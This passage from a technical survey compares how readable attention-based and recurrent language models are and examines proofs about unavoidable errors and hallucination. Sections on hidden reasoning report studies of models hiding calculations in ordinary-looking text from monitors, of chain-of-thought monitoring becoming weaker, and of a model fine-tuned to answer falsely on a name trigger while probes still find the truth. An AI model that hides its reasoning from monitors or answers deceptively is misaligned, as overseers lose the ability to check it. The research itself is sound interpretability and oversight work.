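2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into low, middle and high, and treat all states in one range as the same.
3. Note what the network reports in each range and which range follows each letter.
4. Merge any ranges that give the same report and lead to the same places.

Suppose that the third step produces this table:

| Range | Report | Next range after a | Next range after b |
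|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Even | High | Low |
| Middle | Even | High | Low |
| High | Odd | Middle | High |

The low and middle ranges behave identically, so they merge into one state. The resulting machine has two states, "even" and "odd". The letter a switches between them, and b changes nothing. A person can remember this machine and check it against the network on new strings.

If two network states in the same range lead to different ranges after the same letter, the division is too coarse and the researcher has to refine it. This work grows quickly with the size of the state. With three ranges per number, a state of three numbers has 27 combinations and a state of 100 numbers has about 5 × 10⁴⁷. A network visits only some of them, but extraction is still practical mainly for networks with a few units. It also works best when the task needs only a few states, and nobody knows of a small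 automaton that predicts English text.

Researchers have also fully analyzed very small Transformers. Elhage and colleagues reduced a one-layer model to tables, and Wen and colleagues worked out how a two-layer model can match brackets. The success of automata extraction is therefore evidence about small networks on simple tasks and cannot show that recurrence would keep a large language model readable.

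### The same tools on models of equal size

For a fairer comparison, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, applied three Transformer tools to Mamba and RWKV. One was steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its residual stream. The vector is the difference between two averages:

v = average of h with the behaviour − average of h without it,

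where h is the running vector at a given layer. The researchers then added v multiplied by a number, usually between −3 and 3, while the model answered multiple-choice questions.

The closest match was between Mamba 2.8B and BTLM 3B, a Transformer trained on the same text. The largest effect of steering at any layer in Mamba was a change of 0.15 in the probability of expressing a wish to survive. In BTLM, it was a change of 0.2 in the probability of choosing a hallucinated answer. Steering works on both models, but these maximums are for different behaviours, so they are a poor measure of which model is easier to control. Flattery of the user barely changed in either. Among models with 7 billion parameters, some behaviours responded less to steering in RWKV than in Llama 2, but the effects in RWKV were more consistent from layer to layer.

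Paulo and colleagues expected recurrent models to be easier to steer because of their compressed state. They could steer by changing the state directly. When they asked RWKV for a story about dogs and added a state vector made from the instructions "Use French" and "Write in English", it wrote the story in French. But changing both the state and the residual stream was only slightly more effective than changing one of them.

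Another of their tools, the tuned lens, shows which next word a model favours partway through its layers. A simpler version, the logit lens, treats the running vector at a middle layer as if it were the final one and converts it into word probabilities. The tuned lens first corrects for the difference between layers:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A h + b),

where A and b are learned separately for each layer. In three sizes of Mamba and one of RWKV, the predictions improved steadily with depth, as they do in Transformers. The uncorrected lens did badly on Mamba's early layers because Mamba uses the same table to turn words into vectors and vectors back into words, so these layers decode to the word the model has just read.

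In the last test, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Mamba and BTLM to answer wrongly when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and correctly when "Alice" did. Probes trained only on easy questions with "Alice" could still pick out the correct answer to hard questions with "Bob". They scored above 70% on Mamba, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect, and BTLM gave similar results. Models of both kinds can therefore give a false answer even when a probe can find the correct one in their internal vectors. In this artificial case, the false answers came from the training and not from illegible internals.

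All three tools work on the residual stream, which Mamba and RWKV share with Transformers. This helps explain why the tools carried over so well, but it also limits what the results show about recurrence. Only the steering experiments acted on the recurrent state, which is what distinguishes these models, and being able to steer the state does not explain what it contains.

### Circuits and sources in Mamba

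Circuit tracing examines the recurrent mechanism more directly. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, traced the Mary-and-John task in a 370-million-parameter Mamba model, which got about 96% of such sentences right. They worked out part of the circuit and adapted an automatic tool for finding circuits. They describe the results as initial evidence that such tools work well on Mamba.

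The circuit found in Mamba differs from the one in GPT-2 small. As *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) summarises the difference, GPT-2 small uses 26 attention heads, while Mamba shifts the names one position forward and performs the key operations in its state at layer 39. Using one layer instead of 26 heads doesn't necessarily make Mamba's circuit simpler. The account of it is only partial, and we can know that information passes through a layer without knowing how that layer stores and retrieves a name.

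Recurrence also doesn't guarantee that a behavior has a single explanation. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) reports that attempts to locate the cause of one phenomenon in Mamba-2 don't yield a unique answer. Méloux and colleagues similarly found several valid circuits in small networks without attention. Barez and colleagues write that researchers have adapted methods for finding and rewriting individual facts in a model to recurrent architectures, with varying success.

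For models like Mamba, it is even possible to recover something like an attention pattern. The update given earlier was h_t = A h_(t−1) + B x_t. Substituting the same formula for each earlier state gives

h_t = B x_t + A B x_(t−1) + A² B x_(t−2) + …,

which is a sum with one term per token. In the example of "Mary hurt herself", where A halves the old state and B leaves the new token unchanged, the terms are as follows.

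| Source | Multiplier | Vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 0.25 | (4, 0) | (1, 0) |
| hurt | 0.5 | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |
| herself | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| State after "herself" | | | (2, 2) |

The multipliers show the sources of the state (2, 2), which can't be identified from the state alone. In Mamba the table A depends on the current token, so each multiplier is the product of all the A's since the source token. The sum is still exact if an observer records those A's for a text. LaTIM, a method cited in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, measures interactions between tokens in Mamba.

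But these multipliers have the same weaknesses as attention weights. For example, "Mary" has half the multiplier of "hurt" but contributes a vector of the same length. An LSTM can't be broken down this exactly, because its gates depend on the previous state and it passes the result through a nonlinear function at every step. So the recurrent models whose sources are easiest to list are the ones mathematically closest to attention.

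A hybrid model would allow a tighter comparison, because its attention layers and recurrent layers learn from the same data and write to the same residual stream. Paulo and colleagues left out the hybrid StripedHyena because, with its attention blocks, it didn't meet their definition of a recurrent network. Even in a hybrid, one type of layer might be easier to read because of the job it does. If the attention layers looked up exact words and the recurrent layers kept a running summary, the lookups would probably be easier to describe whichever type of layer performed them.

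### Who calls attention more opaque?

*Not All Attention Is Equal*, a recent survey (Singh, 2026), says that the expressiveness that makes attention powerful "also makes it opaque", and points to the thousands of heads in a 70-billion-parameter Transformer and their dense attention patterns. This argument is about scale and does not compare attention with recurrence, so it does not show that attention is harder to inspect.

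Singh's survey scores 21 designs for interpretability on a scale of 1 to 10, and recurrent models do no better than the standard Transformer. The standard Transformer and Mamba-2 get 6, while the original Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM (a modern descendant of the LSTM) get 5. Longformer and BigBird, which restrict the positions each token can attend to, get 7.

These scores are one person's judgement. Singh assumes that each could be off by a point either way, enough to erase or reverse the gap between 6 and 5. The scores also mainly reflect which tools and theories exist for a design. The original Mamba loses points because its states lack an equivalent of attention weights, but visible weights are only weak evidence of how a model works, as Singh acknowledges.

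The survey also combines interpretability with efficiency and expressiveness into an overall ranking. Singh tested this ranking 200,000 times, each time randomly changing the scores by up to one point. When the three criteria had equal weight, on average a design moved by more than one place in 67% of runs. Such a ranking can help organise a literature, but it cannot settle which architecture is more opaque.

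### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Recurrence may also make a model harder to follow. In a Transformer, information can move up through the layers and across to later positions, but it can return from a late layer to an early one only when the model writes a token and then reads it as input. If a calculation needs more consecutive steps than the layers can perform, the model therefore has to write intermediate results in the text, where a person can look for them. A model that feeds its internal vectors back to its early layers can continue the calculation without writing anything.

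Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this argument into a measurement. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations a model can perform between two points people can read, such as two written tokens. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of 3, because four additions can happen at once, then two, then one.

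Their bounds depend on the number of layers L, the length of the vectors D and the number of tokens T. In the last row, C is the number of hidden reasoning steps. The formulas show how depth grows and leave out constant factors.

| Design | Growth of opaque depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D |
| Transformer that reasons in hidden vectors | C × L × (log T + log D) |

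Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated that the longest chain of hidden steps in Gemma 3 27B, a Transformer made by Google, is at most 11,662 steps at the model's maximum text length. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to this upper bound. In the recurrent network, every token can add another step to the chain, so the bound grows in proportion to the text's length.

That bound describes networks like the LSTM better than it describes Mamba. The updates in Mamba and RWKV are associative, so a computer can combine them in groups before the starting state is available. If one token's update is "halve the state and add 3" and the next is "halve it and add 1", the two together are "quarter it and add 2.5". Pairs can then be combined into fours, and fours into eights, so combining 1,024 updates takes ten rounds. If we count only unavoidable steps, the depth of such a layer grows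 with the logarithm of the text length, as in a Transformer. Recurrence over a text's words therefore does not always permit long hidden reasoning.

It can still add some depth. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that Kimi-K3, which uses recurrent layers called Gated DeltaNets, has considerably more depth per layer than standard Transformers. They consider this somewhat concerning. Their estimate for a standard Transformer is

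depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

where d is the length of the vectors, S is the length of the text, and both logarithms are rounded up. With 60 layers, vectors of length 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens, this gives 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920.

Designs that repeat whole layers increase depth more. A looped Transformer sends its vectors through the same block of layers several times before it writes a token. If the model in this example ran all its layers eight times, its depth would be 39,360. A latent-reasoning model feeds its final vector back in as the next input instead of a written word, and with 1,000 of these steps the depth would be 4.92 million. Among open-source models that reason in text, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000.

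A high number means that the design permits a lot of hidden reasoning, but a trained model may not perform that much. The calculation behind a single token is also no easier to read when the number is low, because in an ordinary Transformer that calculation includes all the heads and features.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Looping became a public issue in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. In *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*, The Information reported that a technique behind the model's improvement also made it reveal less of its thinking. Reece (2026) notes in *Astra* that the technique was said to be recurrent depth, another name for looping. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, Kahn (2026) reported fears that the technique was a step towards models with opaque reasoning. In *GPT-6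 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) treated the looped architecture as a rumour.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In the same debate, he called the monitoring of written reasoning fragile and said it was getting worse "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

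Sheffield and colleagues say Astra's written reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of OpenAI's earlier models. They say the cause is unclear, but they think greater depth could be a significant factor. The models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, they say, so depth could have increased two- or threefold. Without a version of Astra that differs only in whether it loops, we can't tell from this case whether looping made the difference.

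### Reading hidden reasoning steps

Researchers can directly test smaller models with public weights. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) studied two latent-reasoning designs, Coconut and CODI, built on GPT-2 small and a one-billion-parameter version of Llama. Each model took six hidden steps before answering.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe first cut the hidden steps short to see whether the answers changed. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models rarely needed any of the steps, whereas models that reasoned in text needed 47–98% of theirs. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe gave models the same training and compared answers with and without hidden steps, latent reasoning had almost no advantage, so the improvement it had seemed to bring on these puzzles probably came from the training.

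On arithmetic problems, the models did use their hidden steps, and many of those steps were readable. In one problem, Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. When the researchers converted the hidden vectors into words, the top results at three steps were 30, 40 and 70, which are the two subtotals and the answer. A search through the ten most likely words at each step recovered the full expected reasoning for up to 65–93% of correctly answered problems, depending on the model.

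This is encouraging, but the training made it likely. Coconut and CODI learn from worked solutions, and in Coconut each hidden step replaces a written one. A model that learned to reason in hidden steps without worked solutions might represent those steps quite differently.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also searched for reasoning steps without knowing the expected solution, and checked each candidate step by changing the prompt and testing whether the hidden vectors changed accordingly. They found a verified chain of steps for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones. This is one of the few results in which poor readability and errors occur together. But the errors may explain the poor readability, since a model that never worked out the right steps may leave no coherent chain to find.

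### Reading looped models

Looped models could be easier to inspect than ordinary deep models if every loop did the same thing. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) found partial support for this in four models. In three of them, the vectors settled towards fixed points, which are values that another loop leaves unchanged. (If each loop halves a number and adds 1, a start at 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2.) Each layer in the block had its own fixed point, and the layer's attention patterns became stable as the vectors approached that point. Someone who understands one of these later loops therefore understands much of what the loops after it do.

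The loops also often repeated the stages that an ordinary Transformer goes through once, such as mixing information across positions and later refining the next word. But Ouro, the fourth model, kept drifting when run for many loops, and Huginn mixed information in a way that did not resemble any ordinary Transformer that Blayney and colleagues knew of.

*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) compared looped and ordinary models on a task whose intermediate steps are known. Each model reads a shuffled list of links that form a ring of 16 points and must identify the point a given number of steps from the start. The looped model ran a block of four layers eight times, and the ordinary one had 32 separate layers, so both performed the same number of layer operations.

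In the looped model, probes could read the points along the route one after another, a few layers apart. For a four-step question, the answer was readable by layer 16. In the ordinary model, no point after the start was readable in the first 25 layers, then all of them became readable between layers 26 and 30. By replacing the looped model's vectors partway through with vectors from a question with a different start, the researchers confirmed that it used these intermediate points to reach its answer.

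On this task, looping, a form of recurrence, made the reasoning easier to follow, but ordinary models could also solve it. At one learning rate, four of five ordinary models and all five looped ones succeeded, which shows that a network can reach the right answer even when a probe can't detect its intermediate steps in most of its layers. Looped models learned the task under a wider range of training conditions. Looping may have improved both readability and accuracy, without poor readability causing the failures.

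Readability depended on training as well as architecture. When Sesodia and colleagues also trained the ordinary model to predict the answer from some of its middle layers, it developed a similar sequence of readable steps. They cite earlier work on Huginn that found little evidence of a step-by-step chain across its loops.

Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, likewise found no readable chain in a looped model with 30 million parameters. The model had learned 2,000 invented facts and answered questions that required linking as many as ten of them. The correct answer reached first place on 334 of 340 questions, usually in a sudden jump, but the intermediate facts never became readable when Lam-Muir converted the vectors into words. Those facts may still have been present in another form, because Lam-Muir converted the vectors using only the model's own output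 table, while Sesodia and colleagues trained probes for each step.

Even when the steps are readable, each loop may not perform the same step. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained a two-layer block to follow a route of eight links. On some routes it advanced mainly one link per loop, and on others mainly two. The same weights can therefore perform different operations depending on their input vectors.

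They also traced the choice between operations in Ouro-2.6B to the attention patterns of 16 heads. The model read about a letter passing from person to person and had to identify who held it after eight transfers. It got none of 256 questions right until the researchers added a learned adjustment to the vectors before each later loop, which raised the score to 251. When they removed the adjustment but copied in the 16 heads' attention patterns from the adjusted run, the model got 248 right. Copying the values that the heads retrieved instead of the patterns gave no correct answers.

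Attention patterns accounted for most of the effect in this model, unlike in the recurrent text classifiers where Jain and Wallace could often shuffle the attention weights with little change in the predictions. A model that is recurrent in depth can still depend on attention, and inspecting it may require the same tools as inspecting an ordinary Transformer.

### Written reasoning can be unfaithful too

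The case against hidden reasoning depends on written reasoning being informative. Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, although it has helped people judge how far to trust an output. If a model can work out an answer within its layers, its written explanation need not match that computation.

For longer calculations, the text has to carry information from one step to the next, but that information need not be in plain language. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a Transformer can in principle hide a calculation in ordinary-looking text, and expect that enough training for this purpose would eventually succeed. They also cite tests in which language models that needed written reasoning to solve a task struggled to hide that reasoning from a monitor. How readable the text remains depends partly on training, because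 reinforcement learning rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers, whether or not a person can follow it. Sheffield and colleagues' depth measure stays the same even if the text becomes garbled.

The limit on hidden steps also helps little with simple factual errors. Stating that the capital of Saudi Arabia is Jeddah probably takes far fewer consecutive steps than a Transformer has available for one token. A model can make that mistake without writing out any reasoning, even if its architecture would require it to write out a longer argument.

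## Proofs about which errors the architecture makes unavoidable

Some errors follow from a model's design, however it is trained. Researchers have proved several such results about attention, each under conditions that real models may not meet. Others have proved that language models will produce some false statements for statistical reasons, and those proofs don't involve attention.

### Attention over long texts

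Softmax tends to spread attention more thinly as a text gets longer. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, turned this into a theorem. Suppose that every attention score in a model lies between −A and A. A token gets the largest possible weight when its own score is A and all the other scores are −A. With n tokens, that weight is

e^A / (e^A + (n − 1)e^(−A)) ≤ e^(2A) / (n − 1).

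For A = 2, the numbers are as follows.

| Tokens | Largest possible weight | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.353 | 0.546 |
| 1,001 | 0.052 | 0.055 |
| 10,001 | 0.0054 | 0.0055 |

Hahn then showed, layer by layer, that changing any single token except the last alters the vector the model uses for its prediction by at most a constant divided by n, the input length.

This matters for tasks in which every token affects the answer, such as parity, which asks whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. Interpreting a long chain of "it is not true that it is not true that …" is the same task. Changing one digit from 0 to 1 always reverses the right answer, but in a long string it hardly changes the model's output. The model therefore can't classify both strings correctly with high confidence, and its predictions approach chance as the strings grow. A recurrent network can avoid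 this by storing the parity so far and flipping it at every 1.

The theorem limits confidence more than accuracy. A model that gives "even" a probability of 50.001% for one string and 49.999% for the other is barely better than chance by the usual training measure, but picking the more likely answer makes it right both times. Hahn notes that proving a comparable limit on accuracy would settle a major open problem in complexity theory. A limit on accuracy does hold for "hard" attention, a simplified version in which each head attends only to the position with the highest score. In that version, a small share of the tokens can be fixed so that the heads attend to them and the output depends on almost none of the others.

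For real models, the constant in the theorem is very large. After k layers it is H^k C^(2k) D, where H is the number of heads per layer, D is the size of the change to the token's vector, and C is at least 2(1 + e^(2A)). With two layers of eight heads, A = 2 and D = 1, the constant is about 10 billion, so the theorem is not useful for texts shorter than billions of tokens.

The scores can also grow. To give one token half of the attention weight, a head needs A = ½ ln(n − 1), which is only 3.5 for a thousand tokens and 6.9 for a million. Hahn points out that one can build a Transformer that is perfect up to any maximum length, as long as its layers, heads or weights may grow with that length.

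Rescaling the attention output also avoids the limit in Hahn's theorem, because it magnifies small differences. With this step, Wen and colleagues' bracket model with uniform attention stays perfect at any length. Hahn's definition of a Transformer does not include rescaling, and Hahn does not regard the theorem as conclusive evidence about practical systems.

### A fixed number of layers

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a limit that does not depend on the size of the scores. They compared Transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that compute in rounds. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a given number of its inputs are 1, such as three out of five. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input is, with a number of gates that grows moderately with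 the input length n (like n² or n³, not 2ⁿ).

Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a Transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0, assuming its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text length. This limit exists because a Transformer processes all positions at once and uses the same number of layers however long the text is.

Parity lies within TC0, because a circuit can count all the 1s at once, regardless of their order. Tracking a series of swaps is harder. Suppose five balls lie in positions 1 to 5, and the instructions are to swap the balls in positions 3 and 5, then those in 1 and 3. The ball that started in position 5 moves to 3 and then to 1. If the swaps happen in the opposite order, it ends in position 3.

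A solver can combine the swaps in groups, like the updates in Mamba, which takes ten rounds for a thousand swaps and twenty for a million. According to a widely held conjecture, TC0 ≠ NC1, no fixed number of rounds is enough for every length. (NC1 contains the problems that gates with two inputs can solve in a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the length.)

Ordinary tasks can contain the same problem. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) give the examples of running a program, following who holds which coin in a story, and tracking a chess game from a list of moves. Their chess proof uses a notation that gives only each move's starting and target squares, and they note that standard notation may make the task easier.

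The theorem doesn't give the length at which a particular model will fail, and adding layers lets a model handle longer inputs. It also doesn't cover a model that takes its own output as input, which can record where the ball is after every swap. Precision also matters, because earlier proofs that Transformers can compute anything a computer can assumed unlimited precision.

This limit could account for errors that become more common as a problem needs more steps. It does not directly explain brittle reasoning, because a small change to a problem need not add steps. It may contribute indirectly, because a model that cannot carry out a full procedure might learn a shortcut instead.

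### Finding a grandfather

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, asked whether a single attention layer can combine two facts from its prompt. Suppose the prompt lists the fathers of n children, including Ada, then the fathers of n men, and ends with the question "Who is Ada's paternal grandfather?" In the first list, Ada's father is Ben, and in the second, Ben's father is Carl, so the second lookup depends on the result of the first.

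In their proof, Grace has the first list, Faye has the second, and Xavier has to answer the question. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message but can't talk to each other. Grace only needs to send "Ben". Faye doesn't know that Xavier needs Ben's entry, so her message has to cover every man on her list. There are nⁿ possible lists, and telling them all apart takes n log₂ n bits. If Faye sends fewer, at least two different lists produce the same message, and for some man Xavier can't tell which answer is right.

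An attention layer faces the same bottleneck. At the position that has to produce the answer, each head computes a weighted sum of value vectors and divides it by the sum of the weights before division. Faye's part of the text affects this result only through one vector of d numbers and one further number. With H heads and p bits per number, that is H(d + 1)p bits. If this is less than n log₂ n, the layer's chance of error on random lists is at least

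(n log₂ n − H(d + 1)p) / (3n log₂ n).

In a layer with eight heads, value vectors of 64 numbers and 16 bits per number, Faye's list can influence the answer through 8 × 65 × 16 = 8,320 bits. With 1,024 men on the list, the task needs 1,024 × 10 = 10,240 bits, so the layer gets at least 1,920 / 30,720 = 6.25% of such questions wrong. One layer of GPT-3, with 96 heads and value vectors of 128 numbers, has about 198,000 bits at the same precision. The bound would apply to that layer only if the list had more than about 14,000 men, which is too many to fit in GPT-3's 2,048-token context window.

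A second layer removes the obstacle. The first layer can copy "Ben" to the question's position, and the second can use it to search for Ben's father, much as an induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not hold for multiple layers, although they suspect that the weakness remains.

Writing an intermediate step such as "Ada's father is Ben" before answering also helps. For long chains of lookups, however, the paper proves that the number of written steps a single layer may need grows at least in proportion to √(n/(Hdp)). It also suggests changing the softmax calculation, but warns that a change that makes the proof no longer apply would not guarantee better performance.

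They present their work as a search for the root causes of hallucination, and illustrate it with mistakes that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard had made by January 2024. In one prompt, Aya is the father of Bob, Charlie is the father of Cindy, and Bob is Cindy's mother. When asked whether Aya has a grandchild, Bard answered no. The theorem can't explain this mistake, because the puzzle has only four people and the models have many layers.

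Another of their results, which covers Transformers with many layers, shows that a Transformer can run in memory that grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length. If the conjecture L ≠ NL is true, that is too little memory to determine in every case whether a chain of permitted steps leads from a starting point to a goal. Like the TC0 result, this limit applies only when the prompt is sufficiently long and the model answers without writing intermediate steps.

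### Recurrent models with the same limits

Attention doesn't seem to be responsible for the limit on ordered steps, because models that replace it with recurrence can have the same limit. Merrill and colleagues proved that Mamba and an earlier design, S4, are also confined to TC0. Both are state-space models, a family of recurrent models with linear updates.

In Mamba, the matrices A that update the state are diagonal, so they scale each number in the state separately. Doubling a number and then tripling it gives the same result as tripling it first, so a circuit can compute the product of all the matrices at once. The result of a series of swaps can depend on their order, which a product of diagonal matrices can't represent.

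Merrill and colleagues also trained models on three artificial tasks that each involved combining a long sequence of operations from a set of 60. A one-layer recurrent network with a nonlinear update learned all three at every length tested. On the two tasks where order matters, Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers to reach 90% accuracy as sequences got longer. One of these two tasks lies inside TC0, so the circuit theorem can't explain why these architectures needed more layers for it. The cause may be a stricter limit on the architectures or the difficulty of learning the solution.

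*The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024) extends the circuit result for Mamba to much higher precision, where the number of bits in each number grows as a power of the text length. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) adapts the argument about Faye and Grace to one-layer state-space models.

Merrill and Sabharwal had suggested in 2022 that the common cause of these limits is parallelism. Training a large model is practical only if the computer can process many tokens of a text at once. They speculated that any architecture as parallel as the Transformer would have similar limits, and called this the parallelism tradeoff.

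Later work found more room for improvement than this suggests. In *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied DeltaNet and RWKV-7, two recurrent designs whose updates mix the numbers in the state. These designs can solve ordered tracking problems that Transformers cannot solve if the usual conjecture holds. For texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, this extra ability makes the minimum parallel running time only about three times as long. Nonlinear networks such as the LSTM can do still more, but probably need 16 to 20 times as long. Trained models behaved as the theory predicts on two artificial tasks. Only nonlinear networks did well at finding whether two points in a graph are connected. DeltaNet and RWKV-7 also learned to multiply long series of matrices, but Transformers and Mamba did not.

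Small design choices can matter as much as the choice between attention and recurrence. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) cites a proof by Grazzi and colleagues that linear recurrent models of limited precision can't compute parity if the multipliers in their updates (the eigenvalues) are all positive. A model can track parity by multiplying a number by −1 at every 1 in the string and reading the number's sign, but positive multipliers never change that sign.

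Recurrent models also have a weakness that attention avoids. If the question about Ada comes after the lists, a recurrent model has to store both lists in its state before the question specifies what to look up. A fixed-size state will be too small if the lists are long enough. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes this as the tradeoff for better state tracking, and hybrid models are meant to combine both strengths. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) tested whether the expected strengths of attention and recurrence appear in individual predictions.

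### Facts with no pattern

None of these limits explains why a model invents a stranger's birthday, because recalling a birthday takes no long computation and the date isn't in the prompt. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala traced such errors to facts that are rare in the training data. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended the argument to questions and to models that can answer "I don't know". They state that the argument does not depend on Transformers or on predicting one word at a time.

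The paper's main result connects producing true statements with recognising them. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with sizes |V| and |E|. The training text follows a distribution p and contains only valid statements. The model gives each statement x a probability q(x), and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to E.

Now imagine a test in which half of the statements come from the training distribution and half are errors chosen at random. The model's own probabilities serve as the classifier, which accepts x as valid if q(x) is greater than 1/|E|. Let m be the share of statements that it misclassifies. It can go wrong in two ways:

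1. It accepts an error. The test presents any given error with probability 1/(2|E|), while the model produces an accepted one with probability greater than 1/|E|. Accepted errors therefore contribute at least twice as much to err as to m.
2. It rejects a valid statement. Let B be the set of all rejected statements. The valid ones among them contribute p(B)/2 to m. The model gives B a total probability of at least p(B) − δ, where δ is the difference between q(B) and p(B). At most |V| statements in B are valid, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so they account for at most |V|/|E| of this total. The rest, at least p(B) − |V|/|E| − δ, is probability that the model gives to errors.

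Adding the two parts gives

err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

In an invented example, the world contains ten people, and each statement gives one person's birthday. There are 10 valid statements and 10 × 364 = 3,640 errors. Each person is equally likely to come up. The table compares two models that have learned only eight of the birthdays: one guesses the other two at random, and one never mentions those two people.

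| | Guesses | Stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each known birthday | 0.100 | 0.125 |
| Misclassified, m | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Difference, δ | 0 | 0.200 |
| Lower bound on err | 0.197 | Below 0 |
| Actual err | 0.199 | 0 |

Both models reject the two unknown true birthdays, so they do equally badly on the test. The silent model avoids errors by giving the eight known birthdays more probability than they have in the training distribution, which makes δ large. Ordinary pretraining discourages this, because when a model gives too much probability to the statements above the threshold, moving some of it to the others lowers the training loss. A well-trained model should therefore have a small δ. A model with a small δ is roughly calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often things occur.

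The number of facts a model can't know depends on how often facts appear in its training data. Alan Turing found that the share of observations seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, about 20% of the birthday facts that come up later will be missing from that data. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

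The exact bound is lower because it subtracts δ, 2/364 for birthdays, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With δ = 0, the 20% becomes 18% for 100 million examples and about 8% for one million. The theorem also assumes the facts have no pattern, so nobody could work out one birthday from the others. It would not apply to sums or spelling, where a model can learn a rule.

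*Innovation* (2026) notes that, in the original theory, Kalai and Vempala define a fact as any statement that can occur in the source documents. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it produced a true statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

A finished product can avoid these errors. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". After pretraining, developers could also train a language model to abstain, though this would make it less calibrated in the sense of the theorem.

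"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that common tests discourage models from saying "I don't know". If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing never lowers the expected score. Even a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

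They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, the deduction is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would then average 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point by answering, so it does better to abstain. It is plausible that models keep guessing because developers pursue benchmark scores, but the theorem does not establish this.

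### Is hallucination built into the Transformer?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, go much further and argue that hallucination results from the Transformer's structure and that no further training can remove it. They draw on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who held that people understand things through their involvement in a world, including their sense of time and what they care about. They argue that a Transformer relates words only to other words, so when a prompt calls for an understanding of the world that it lacks, it must still continue the text and will produce something fluent but false.

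Ackermann and Emanuilov's main example is a prompt that says Aristotle learned from Galileo, who lived about 1,900 years later, and asks how this influenced Aristotle's philosophy. A model may accept the premise because the two names often appear in similar texts. Ackermann and Emanuilov concede that current leading models are less likely to make this mistake, but they think the improvement filters out errors without fixing the underlying defect. They also note that a model that accepts the premise can often give both men's dates when asked. This suggests that the model has the relevant information but failed to use it, which is a more specific fault than having no grasp of time.

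This argument is philosophical, and no theorem supports its claim of inevitability. It assumes that the model cannot "suspend, defer, or abstain". A language model must produce another token, but the next tokens can be "I don't know". The database system that Kalai and colleagues describe shows that a system can answer in words without inventing facts, and nothing in the attention formula prevents a Transformer from abstaining in the same way.

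Most of the argument would also apply to other architectures. Ackermann and Emanuilov attribute hallucination to writing one token at a time, self-attention, training on human text, and fine-tuning that rewards complete answers. Recurrent language models share all of these except self-attention. Ackermann and Emanuilov object to explanations based on gaps in the data because hallucinations persist after fine-tuning, but scoring that rewards guessing could account for this without appealing to Heidegger's philosophy. The two accounts largely agree on the effect of fine-tuning.

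### Readable models with unavoidable errors

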